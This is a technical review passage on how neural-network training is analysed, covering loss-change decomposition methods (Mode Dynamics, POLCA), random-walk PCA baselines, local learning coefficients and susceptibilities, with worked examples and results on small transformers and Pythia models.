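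The next experiments trained 675 tiny transformers on three tasks. All the models reached perfect accuracy on their training sequences, but the effective number of modes averaged 3.8 for copying a token, 11.0 for induction and 13.0 for memorising random labels. Individual runs varied by 3 or 4 on the last two tasks, which is more than the gap of 2 between their averages, so the number of modes isn't a reliable way to tell whether a model has learned a rule or memorised its examples.

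Honarvar removed the leading modes during training to test whether learning depends on them. A one-layer transformer reads sequences such as C A B D A and has to output B, the token that followed A earlier. After a normal run, Honarvar ranked the modes by their effect on the outputs. Honarvar then restarted training from the same initial weights, but at every step subtracted the part of the gradient that pointed along the chosen modes, so the parameters could not move in those directions.

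One control removed modes with a similar amount of movement but less effect on the outputs. Another removed the leading modes after shuffling which parameters they involved within each parameter block, such as a weight matrix. The table gives accuracy on 216 new sequences at step 7,000, averaged over five runs. Normal training reached 95.7%.

| Directions removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
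| Leading modes | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement but less effect | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Leading modes with shuffled parameters | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Picking at random from the three tokens other than A would give 33% accuracy, so without its leading mode the model had learned almost nothing useful for new sequences. The controls make it unlikely that removing an arbitrary direction would have had the same effect. Removing five modes did less damage than removing three, so the results don't show that each additional mode contributes. The runs without the leading mode had reached 34.6% accuracy when training stopped at step 10,000, and they might have recovered with more training.

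The experiment shows that training used a particular direction, but it doesn't show what the model computes with it. The usual induction circuit needs two layers, and this model has one, so the model must solve the task in some other way. Every pair in the test, such as "A, then B", also occurred in the training sequences, and only the positions and the other tokens were new. A model could therefore do well on this test without being able to handle an unfamiliar pair.

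### An R² of 0.967 with no correct predictions

Honarvar also analysed 51 public checkpoints of Pythia 70M, which give 50 updates and so 50 modes. The outputs are the model's logits, which are its scores for all 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary, after subtracting their average. Honarvar ranked the modes by their effect on 128 passages and tested the reconstruction on 128 others. The last column shows how often the reconstruction and the trained model gave the highest score to the same token.

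| Modes kept | R² for the change in logits | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.728 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.858 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.967 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.9998 | 77.3% |

The two measures can disagree because R² depends on every logit, while the prediction depends only on which one is highest. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens that start with equal scores, and the model is completing "I like my coffee with cream and":

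| | sugar | honey | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | +4.0 | +3.0 | −7.0 |
| Reconstructed change | +3.3 | +3.7 | −7.0 |

The squared errors add up to 0.98 and the squared changes to 74, so R² is 0.987, but the reconstruction predicts "honey" and the model predicts a different word. If the reconstruction made the same mistake in every passage, its prediction would never match the model's.

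This can happen much more easily with a real vocabulary. An R² of 0.967 leaves a typical error of about 18% of the typical change, and any of 50,303 other tokens can score higher than the right one. The trained model's top token was not among the 20-mode reconstruction's top 50 for any of the 128 passages. One likely reason is that much of the change in logits is the same in every passage. For example, training lowers the scores of rare tokens almost everywhere. Reproducing this change raises the R² but doesn't help to choose between "sugar" and "honey".

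Most of the disagreement with all 50 modes comes from numerical error. The table uses two points between neighbouring checkpoints. With eight points, the full updates give the model's top prediction 97.7% of the time. Leaving out modes reduces agreement more. With 101 checkpoints and eight points, updates built from 80 of the 100 modes agreed with the model on 64.1% of passages, compared with 96.9% for the full updates.

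The ranking of modes also depends on the measure. The five modes with the largest effect on the logits gave an R² of 0.728, and the five that moved most gave 0.134. But the five that moved most agreed with the model's top prediction on 8.6% of passages, while the other five never did. Anyone who claims that a few modes account for what Pythia learned therefore needs to specify which outputs those modes reproduce.

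### Splitting the loss on each example

Kangaslahti and colleagues built on an earlier method called loss change allocation, which divides a change in loss among the parameters. For a small update, each parameter's share is its gradient multiplied by the distance it moved. Their own version, POLCA, replaces single parameters with any chosen directions, and does the calculation separately for each example. For example x, direction b and update t, the share is approximately

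$$\left(b^{\top}\nabla L(x,\theta_t)\right)\left(b^{\top}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\right)$$

They add a correction for the curvature of the loss, though leaving it out made little difference to how well the method found carrying.

Suppose an update moves the parameters by 0.1 along one direction and 0.2 along another, and two examples have these gradients:

| | Gradient along direction 1 | Gradient along direction 2 | Share of direction 1 | Share of direction 2 | Total change in loss |
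|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | −3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Example B | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The two loss curves are identical over this update, but only B's improvement came from movement along direction 2. POLCA adds up the shares over the whole run to give each example a separate curve for each direction. An example can therefore belong to several groups, which helps with what Michaud and colleagues call polygenic tokens.

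Kangaslahti and colleagues apply the method to directions of high curvature, along which the slope of the loss changes fastest. These are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. In the arithmetic experiment, they added one direction every 200 steps until they had 50, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. They then discarded the directions along which the average loss had increased. For each remaining direction, they also left out the predictions whose own loss had increased along it, on average nearly half of them. A clustering algorithm grouped the remaining curves and set aside any that fitted no group.

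In the three-digit addition task, the skill of carrying did not show up in ordinary loss curves. For each method, the table shows the largest share of carries in any cluster. The last column gives the share of clusters that improved suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Most carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late sudden improvement |
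|---|---|---|
| Loss on each prediction | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation, single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA, high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

The comparison with ordinary loss curves is a little unfair, because POLCA produces a new set of clusters for every direction and the table reports the best one. Loss change allocation, using 50 parameters, had just as many attempts and still did worse. Random directions found carries almost as well as high-curvature ones, but high curvature mattered much more for finding late improvements.

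The digit and carry labels come from the rules of addition, which let Kangaslahti and colleagues compute whether a digit needs a carry. POLCA produces only numbered groups of predictions. The researchers also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on this task, so the experiment is a better test of whether POLCA can find carrying than of whether it would have done so without known labels to check against.

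### Labels for English clusters

Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and followed its loss on 12,600 tokens along 30 directions, of which they kept 26. English has no answer key to check the clusters against, so the researchers labelled them in two stages. First, a program tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. A cluster got a simple label if one or two tags covered at least 70% of its examples at one of those four positions. Then the researchers read the ten examples closest to the cluster's centre and wrote a more specific description consistent with the tags.

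In 22 of the 26 directions, at least one cluster got a simple label. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction had a cluster of noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and a cluster of similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. When the loss on one of these two clusters fell, the loss on the other tended to rise. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun that is split into several tokens.

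These results suggest that POLCA can separate grammatical patterns that improve at different times, but the evidence is weaker than for arithmetic. Some parts of speech are very common, so it would help to know how often a random group of tokens would get a simple label. More than one description can also fit the same ten examples. The "to" and "from" cluster, for example, might reflect sentence structure or just frequent word sequences. Researchers could test this by writing sentences that fit only one description and checking whether the loss on them changes at the same time as the cluster's.

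### Different checkpoints and different runs

Both methods need a finished run. Honarvar's modes depend on all the updates, so the mode that seems to drive step 1,000 can change if training continues to step 100,000.

The modes also depend on the choice of checkpoints. In a small induction task, Honarvar compared the five leading modes from checkpoints 100 steps apart with those from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Their overlap was 0.53, where 1 means that the two sets of modes span the same space. The number of modes needed for 90% of the squared contributions was more stable, at 3 and 2 respectively. But for Pythia 70M, going from 51 to 101 checkpoints raised that number from 13 to 21.

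The 51-checkpoint schedule also has no checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 5,000. A dip like the one Dahiya and Blondin found around step 2,850 in Pythia 160M would fall within a single update, together with everything else the model learned in those 3,000 steps.

Nobody has matched these modes across runs. When Honarvar trained five models that differed only in their initial weights, each needed two to five modes to account for 90% of the squared contributions, but the experiment couldn't show whether they were the same modes. Matching them is difficult partly because a network's hidden units are interchangeable. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, changes the directions of the network's modes but not the function it computes. So two runs could learn the same thing in the same order and still have modes that look unrelated.

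One solution is to compare outputs instead of parameters. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) puts the predictions of several models on the same inputs into one table and computes one set of principal components for all of them. Each run then becomes a curve in a shared space, regardless of how its hidden units are ordered.

Modes can also be separated by how fast they change. Dynamic mode decomposition fits a single matrix A that approximately turns the weights at each checkpoint, θ_t, into the weights at the next, so θ_{t+1} ≈ Aθ_t. Each mode of A has an eigenvalue λ, and the mode's strength is multiplied by λ at every step. With λ = 0.9 a mode halves in about 7 steps, and with λ = 0.99 it takes about 69. Training isn't linear in the parameters, but Koopman theory shows that it becomes linear if we track enough functions of them, possibly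 infinitely many. *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2021) assumes that this kind of linear description is accurate once the network is in a region from which training leads to a fixed point. If so, A can also predict future weights, and *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory* (2020) uses it to replace the optimizer for part of training.

In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) use the eigenvalues to compare runs, because reordering the hidden units doesn't change them. They treat two training processes as equivalent if their eigenvalues match. In networks that classify handwritten digits, the eigenvalues for 5 hidden units were clearly different from those for 40, while the eigenvalues for 10 were much closer to those for 40. The eigenvalues also differed between transformers that grokked, meaning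 that they began to generalise long after fitting their training examples, and transformers that didn't.

Eigenvalues can show that two networks learned at different speeds, but not what they learned. Suppose two networks are identical except that the second starts with the signs of its output weights reversed. Both train on the same questions, with answers of +1 for yes and −1 for no, but all the answers are reversed for the second network. Its whole run then mirrors the first, so the eigenvalues are the same even though the two networks end up giving opposite answers.

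### Random walks look orderly too

Principal component analysis of a recorded run often shows that a few directions account for most of the variation in the parameters. It is tempting to conclude that training followed a simple path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a path with no structure at all gives a similar picture. They considered a random walk in which every step goes in a new random direction. When the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps, and both are large, component k accounts for a share

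$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, and the first 12 together account for about 95%. The reason is that each position contains all the earlier steps, so neighbouring positions are very similar.

The components also change smoothly over time. The first follows half a cosine wave, moving steadily from one extreme to the other, while the second moves away from its starting value and then returns. Someone could easily mistake the second component's turning point for a boundary between two stages of learning.

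Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the theory with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that its path resembled a random walk with a steady drift, which made the first component even stronger. A pure random walk is still a useful baseline. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that one component accounts for 68 to 83% of the variance in its runs, which is less striking given that the first component of a pure random walk already accounts for 61%.

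A better test is whether the components can rebuild a working network. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), two to six components were enough to recover over 95% of the accuracy of small transformers that grokked, which components from a random walk would not do. But the components captured structure that several tasks shared rather than the circuit for any one task, and recovering 99% of the accuracy sometimes took more than 30 components.

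Mode Dynamics decomposes updates instead of positions, which avoids the main problem with the random-walk result, though Honarvar doesn't discuss that result. Independent random steps in a very large space are almost at right angles to one another, so if they have the same length, all their modes are equally strong. But Pythia's updates vary greatly in length because they cover between 4 and 4,000 training steps, and this would produce some strong modes even if the directions were random. Measured by movement alone, the effective number of modes was 16.7 out of 50, and it's hard to tell how much of that concentration reflects coordinated learning.

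The best comparison would be a random walk with the same step lengths as the real run. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) makes this comparison for a text-compression method that also follows a path of repeated updates. With models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real paths needed 82 to 89 percent as many dimensions as the random walks, so the random walks shared most of their apparent simplicity. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the real paths needed about 1.6 times as many dimensions as the random walks.

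Honarvar's controls partly address the objection. When Honarvar randomly reassigned Pythia's modes to different parameters, keeping every length and angle the same, the R² was −0.89. The shape of the path therefore can't explain the reconstruction, which depends on which parameters moved. A harder test would compare the 20 leading modes with 20 random directions from the space spanned by the 50 updates.

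### Learning outside the steep directions

POLCA chooses its directions based on a result from *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018). They found that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly in a small number of high-curvature directions, about one per class, and suggested that most learning might happen in those directions.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained networks normally until over 95% of the gradient's length lay in the steep directions, then kept only the part of each update in those directions. The loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part, the loss fell about as fast as in normal training. The loss didn't stop falling just because training was nearly over, since one image classifier was at only about 53% accuracy at the switch. Restricting the updates to the steep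 directions also stopped progress with other optimizers, including Adam.

Their explanation uses a loss shaped like a narrow valley:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(1000x^2+y^2\right)$$

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slope is 10 along x and 0.5 along y, so the gradient points almost entirely along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. Moving along x can remove the 0.05, but the randomness of the next batch pushes x away from zero again, so all the lasting progress is along y. When Song and colleagues removed this randomness by using the whole dataset at every step, with a small learning rate, the gradient no longer lay in the steep directions.

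Later studies found similar results. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the steep part of the updates barely affected training speed, while rescaling the rest had a large effect. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the result to training split across several machines. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) also repeats it, but adds that training without the steep directions from the start often fails at larger learning rates. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" to mean directions in which training hardly alters the effect of the initial weights, not directions of low curvature, so its report that networks can't learn within the bulk only seems to contradict these findings.

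The objection matters less for Mode Dynamics, which uses the net movement between checkpoints. In the valley, the movements back and forth along x would mostly cancel out, leaving the progress along y. The objection matters more for POLCA, which deliberately looks for high curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues accept that the steepest directions may reflect oscillation rather than learning, so they discard the directions along which the average loss increased. They also expect directions added later, which must be at right angles to the earlier ones, to include more long-term movement.

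The two experiments also differ in that Song and colleagues recalculated the steep directions at every step, whereas POLCA follows each direction through the whole run. A direction that was steep at step 200 could be one in which the model makes steady progress at step 2,000. POLCA's advantage over random directions in finding late improvements, 36% of clusters against 3%, suggests that its directions contain information about the timing of learning, but it doesn't show that most learning happens along them. Adding up the shares for all the directions and comparing the sum with the total fall in loss would show how much of the learning they account for.

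## Loss-landscape geometry and the model's response to patterns in the data

A small change to a neural network's parameters affects the loss most in the steep directions of the loss landscape. Networks also have many directions in which a change barely affects the loss. Suppose a network's output is the product of two parameters, p and q, and the correct output is 1. Every point on the curve pq = 1 is then a perfect solution, so the parameters can move along the curve without changing the loss. Mathematicians call this freedom degeneracy. It is central to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, and some researchers now use it to divide training into stages.

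### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures degeneracy. To define it, start at a minimum of the loss and collect all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher. The volume V of this region shrinks as ε does, and for small ε it follows

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c and m are constants. In the two examples below, m is 1, so the logarithm drops out.

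| | Loss w₁² + w₂² | Loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the region | 3.14 ε | 3.71 √ε |
| Area when ε = 0.01 | 0.0314 | 0.371 |
| Area when ε = 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.0371 |
| LLC | 1 | 1/2 |

When the limit on the loss becomes 100 times stricter, the first region shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. The second landscape has a flatter bottom, where more changes barely affect the loss, so its LLC is lower.

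The LLC is different from curvature. Multiplying w₁² by 1,000 makes the first region narrower but doesn't change the exponent, so the LLC is still 1. In simple landscapes like these, a direction in which the loss rises as a square adds 1/2 to the LLC, a direction in which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. The LLC is therefore a little like a count of the parameters the model is using, and researchers also treat it as a measure of the model's complexity.

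### Estimating the LLC with noise

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC by sampling instead. Their program starts at a checkpoint's parameters, w\*, and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push downhill on the loss, a pull back towards w\*, and some random noise. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. The estimate is

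$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\text{average loss during the walk}-\text{loss at }w^*\right)$$

Here n is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature, which is higher when the noise is weaker relative to the downhill push. If the loss constrains the parameters only loosely, the walk can go far without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low.

A one-parameter example shows why this gives the right number. If the loss is w² and we ignore the pull towards w\*, the walk visits each position with a probability proportional to exp(−nβw²). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the result is 1/4.

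The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the pull towards w\* is too weak, the walk can drift to a better solution elsewhere, and if the steps are too small, the walk ends before the estimate has settled. Settings that work for the final checkpoint can fail for an early one. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues used 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint. Sampling all the checkpoints in the training run took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

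### Stages in a three-million-parameter model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on a subset of the Pile. The model has attention layers but not the feedforward layers that transformers usually have. They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped rising or falling. They used the plateaus to divide the run into five stages, then took other measurements to find out what changed in each.

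| Stage | Steps | Changes in the other measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The predictions come close to bigram statistics, which depend only on the current token |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | The model starts to use each token's position and gets better at common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and the model gains more from a long context |
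| 5 | 17,000 to the end | No significant change found |

The LLC curve showed at which steps the model's complexity changed, but Hoogland and colleagues needed other measurements to identify what the model had learned. To identify bigrams, they compared the model's predictions with counts of which token follows which in the training text. The difference was smallest near step 900, when the model's score was only 0.3 nats worse than the best possible for a bigram predictor. To test whether the model used position, they removed its information about where each token stands. This made almost no difference before step 900 but raised the loss afterwards. They found the induction heads with the same kind of attention test that Olsson and colleagues had used.

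The LLC can't distinguish some models even in principle. For example, the two mirror-image networks that learn opposite yes-or-no answers have matching loss landscapes, so their LLCs are the same at every step.

The stages are still useful because researchers can find them without knowing in advance what to look for. In the language model, the loss curve doesn't clearly show the boundaries between stages. All five runs with different random seeds had the first four stages, although the last stage split further in three of them. The order also fits the finding that larger models' predictions resemble 2-grams before they resemble longer n-grams.

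How well the labels match the stages is harder to judge. So much changes early in training that almost any interval would contain something to report. The bigram result is the most convincing because the score reaches its best value almost exactly at a boundary. The induction circuit fits less neatly because its heads begin to work together during stage 2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs show it, and the attention to previous tokens rises through stages 3 and 4. The last stage covers about two thirds of the run, and the model presumably learned something during it that these measurements missed. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how flat the curve has to be to count as a plateau.

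Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to do linear regression from examples in its context. The LLC again divided training into five stages, while measures of curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries between them. During the third and fourth stages, the LLC estimate fell and many weights in the model's final normalisation layer went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but became worse at learning from unusually large ones. A loss averaged over typical inputs would show only the improvement.

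### Bayesian theory and gradient training

The idea of using plateaus comes from a theory about a different kind of learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of parameters. It spreads probability over all of them, giving more to those that fit the data, and updates this distribution as examples arrive. For a region of parameter space with loss L and LLC λ, the theory defines a free energy, which after n examples is approximately

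$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

Nearly all the probability goes to the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose region A has a loss of 3.0 and an LLC of 10, and region B has a loss of 2.9 and an LLC of 50.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,069 | 3,245 |
| 3,230 | 9,771 | 9,771 |
| 10,000 | 30,092 | 29,461 |

The learner starts with the simpler solution, A. At about 3,230 examples, it switches to B, which fits better but constrains the parameters more. The loss drops and the LLC rises at the switch, so a plateau in the LLC would mark a period when the learner stays with one solution.

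Gradient descent works differently because a network has only one set of parameters at a time and has to move through everything in between to get from A to B. It might never reach B, or it might reach it for reasons unrelated to free energy. The formula also uses the number of examples, not the number of training steps shown on a training curve. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands how the two processes are related in general, and use the theory only as an analogy. To support the analogy, they cite an earlier study of small autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs. In that study, both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched abruptly between ways of encoding the data, and the LLC estimates changed when they did. Hoogland and colleagues also argue that the stages in their transformers are meaningful because most of them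 coincide with independently measurable changes.

This is a reasonable defence of using the LLC to find stages, but it doesn't show that free energy explains why the stages occur. In the theory, a typical transition raises the LLC, as in the example, but the estimated LLC fell during stage 3 of the language model and during two stages of the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but they describe a full explanation of these stages as an open problem.

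Another difficulty with the estimates is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. The sampler should be able to find lower losses nearby, yet with a strong enough pull towards w\* the estimates are stable throughout training. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the sampler might in effect be measuring a different loss function, whose slope is zero at the current parameters.

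### Modes of text

One candidate for this other loss is the loss on a simplified version of the training text. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) defines such a version by splitting the text into data modes. The method starts with a table that has a column for every possible context and a row for every possible next token. Each entry is the probability of the token after that context, multiplied by the square root of the context's probability so that common contexts count for more. The singular value decomposition of this table gives the modes, each of which pairs a pattern in the contexts with a pattern in the next tokens.

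Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, use the example of a full stop, after which the text can continue with either a capitalised word or a new line. Here is a version with three equally common contexts:

| Context ending in a full stop | Capitalised word | New line | Contribution of mode 1 | Contribution of mode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a paragraph | 90% | 10% | 50%, 50% | +40%, −40% |
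| End of a paragraph | 10% | 90% | 50%, 50% | −40%, +40% |
| Unclear | 50% | 50% | 50%, 50% | 0, 0 |

Mode 1 has a strength of 0.71 and represents what usually follows a full stop. Mode 2 has a strength of 0.46 and represents the contrast between the two continuations. It contributes nothing in the unclear context, where both are equally likely.

Removing mode 2 gives a coarser version of the text in which each continuation has a 50% probability after every full stop. Removing modes can leave negative "probabilities", so Chen and Murfet define the coarsened text as the probability distribution closest to the original among those that use only the remaining modes.

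A model that has learned only mode 1 has a loss of 0.69 nats on these three contexts. It has minimised the loss on the coarsened text, but it could still reduce its loss on the real text to 0.45 nats by learning mode 2. If the sampler can't detect mode 2, the model will appear to be at a minimum.

Chen and Murfet prove a result of this kind. Suppose that, wherever the sampler goes, coarsening the text changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. With large enough samples and a constant step size, the LLC estimates for the real and the coarsened text will then, with high probability, differ by no more than about

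$$\frac{n\beta\,Q\,A}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M}+2n\beta\,B$$

γ is the strength of the pull towards w\*, Q is a limit on how steep the loss is, and M is a limit on how fast its gradient changes. Experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia used nβ = 10 and γ = 300. If Q and M were both 10, the difference would be at most 5A + 20B. An estimate that is insensitive to the weak modes therefore describes the geometry of the coarsened text.

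Chen and Murfet assume that A and B are small rather than measuring them. They argue that this is plausible because a model with limited capacity may be unable to learn the rarest patterns, and because fine distinctions are hard to learn before coarse ones. In the full-stop example, the assumption would hold while the model had no way to tell the middle of a paragraph from the end. It could fail as soon as small changes to the parameters would help the model tell them apart.

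With these settings, the proof also requires M to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of M for large transformers, and the largest curvature reported for one small image classifier was about 150. The proof also requires larger batches than researchers use in practice. For these reasons, Chen and Murfet say they have not completely resolved the puzzle about minima.

Their result also suggests that the sampler's temperature controls how much detail the LLC includes. With less noise, the estimate should reflect weaker modes. For example, if a context is always followed by one particular token that occurs nowhere else, the pair forms its own mode. Its strength is the square root of the context's probability, or 0.01 for a context that occurs once in 10,000 tokens. Researchers have mostly studied the temperature to find settings that work, so it is unclear how much changing it would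 move the stage boundaries.

Nobody can calculate the true modes of real text, because that would require the exact probability of every token after every context. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token contexts. Chen and Murfet approximated the modes for contexts of one to three tokens by counting sequences in the Pile, without weighting contexts by how common they are. In one of the strongest modes for two-token contexts, "to" follows phrases such as "in response" and "in order", and in another, a closing bracket follows "(ii" and "(v". These modes are easy to interpret, but they leave out everything that depends on a longer context, including most of what an induction head does.

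### Measuring how part of a model responds

The LLC gives one number for the whole model. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities to find out which parts of the model respond to which patterns in the text. A susceptibility is the estimated response of one component, such as an attention head, to a small change in the training text. The change could be adding more code, or making one token slightly more common after a particular context.

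One can estimate the response without changing the text, because for a small change it is equal to a covariance. For token y after context x,

$$\chi_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(\varphi,\;\ell_{xy}-L\right)$$

Here φ is the rise in the overall loss when only the head's weights vary, ℓ_xy is the loss on this one prediction, and L is the overall loss. Suppose the sampler tries three settings of a head's weights, and we follow two predictions:

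| Sample | Rise in overall loss | Loss on prediction 1, minus overall loss | Loss on prediction 2, minus overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.020 | +0.013 |

Changes to the head that harm the model overall do even more harm to prediction 1, which suggests the head helps the model make it. The same changes improve prediction 2, which suggests the head hinders it. Baker and colleagues call these two effects expression and suppression. Before interpreting the signs, they subtract each head's average susceptibility.

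Multiplying the average of φ by nβ gives an LLC estimate for that head alone, so the head's susceptibility measures roughly how fast this LLC would change as the text changed.

They are also related to the modes of the text. Gordon and colleagues show that the susceptibility of a prediction is a weighted sum of responses to pairs of patterns:

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}\,r_{ij}-\text{constant}$$

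Here i is a context pattern from one mode and j is a next-token pattern from the same or another mode. The weight s_ij measures how well the prediction fits that pair and depends only on the text. The response r_ij depends on the model, and the constant makes the average susceptibility zero. In the full-stop example, the weight for mode 2's own pair of patterns is +0.87 for the two expected continuations, a capitalised word in the middle of a paragraph and a new line at the end of one, and −0.87 for the two unexpected ones. A head that responded only to this pair would therefore have the same susceptibility for the capitalised word and the new line, even though they are different tokens.

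This formula gives researchers a reason to expect that predictions with similar susceptibilities follow similar patterns, but it doesn't let them infer the modes from the susceptibilities. The three-million-parameter model has 16 attention heads, so each prediction has 16 susceptibilities, but the sum contains a vast number of mode pairs. Many different combinations of modes could therefore produce the same 16 numbers. Two predictions can also have similar susceptibilities because the model hasn't learned the pattern that distinguishes them.

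### Induction heads and rows of spaces

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on the model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, made a table of susceptibilities for each layer, and extracted its principal components. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. It mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings, and all the heads in a layer contributed to it about equally.

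The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. The heads on one side were two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, and two induction heads, matching earlier research. This held in all four training runs with different seeds. In the data, the component separated repeated sequences from word endings.

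This is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect real structure in the model. The test was easier than a search without prior knowledge, because the researchers already knew which heads to expect and chose the six kinds of pattern they counted. Susceptibilities measure something different from ablation. In a comparison of two heads on two datasets, they barely correlated with how much the loss on each token rose when the researchers removed the head. A large susceptibility therefore does not by itself show that a prediction would fail without that head.

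Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same model through training. They used UMAP, a program that places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together, to map the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. At step 900, the different kinds of token were mostly mixed. By step 17,500, repeated sequences had moved to one side of the map and word endings to the other. The average susceptibility for repeated sequences was small until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began to rise rapidly some time before step 10,000. This timing roughly agrees with the attention scores, according to which the induction heads mostly developed between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

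Wang and colleagues also found a structure in the maps that they had not been looking for, which they call the spacing fin. By step 9,000, some of the tokens that represent spaces and line breaks had formed a separate cluster, which later joined the main body of the map. The tokens in the fin come after other spaces, and those further out tend to come after longer rows of spaces, in some cases hundreds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model probably develops a way to distinguish and count spaces.

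The evidence for counting is weaker than that for the induction circuit. The susceptibilities vary with the number of preceding spaces, but this could happen if the model only detects that it is in a long gap, without keeping a count. Wang and colleagues don't yet know how the mechanism works. One could test for counting with text in which the number of spaces determines the next token, as it does in some indented code. The fin may also depend on this model's tokenizer, which often treats a space as a separate token. UMAP can distort large distances, so the fin's shape is less informative than the similarity of its tokens' susceptibilities.

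These results come closest to showing both what the model learned and when. The maps can suggest a pattern nobody had labelled, and a sequence of checkpoints shows roughly when the model began to respond to it. The researchers still had to name the pattern themselves, by looking at the tokens in the fin and noticing the spaces before them.

### 510 clusters in Pythia 14M

Gordon and colleagues looked for many more patterns in a slightly larger model, the 14-million-parameter Pythia. They measured the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in context, connected each token to its nearest neighbours, and searched for groups of tokens with many connections to each other and few to the rest. They found 510 clusters.

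Many of the clusters group tokens by their function. An asterisk falls into one set of clusters when it means multiplication and into another when it marks emphasis in formatted text. Opening and closing quotation marks fall into separate clusters. One cluster contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after the subject of a sentence, and another contains various letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. Other clusters are much simpler, such as one containing the word "will" in varied contexts.

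A language model wrote the labels for the clusters, and the researchers reviewed them. They also read longer examples from 30 random clusters and judged that, in most of those clusters, one theme described more than 90% of the examples. This suggests that the clusters are coherent, but a label can be too broad or too narrow and still fit most examples. As with the POLCA clusters, a stronger test would use new sentences that fit only one of two possible descriptions.

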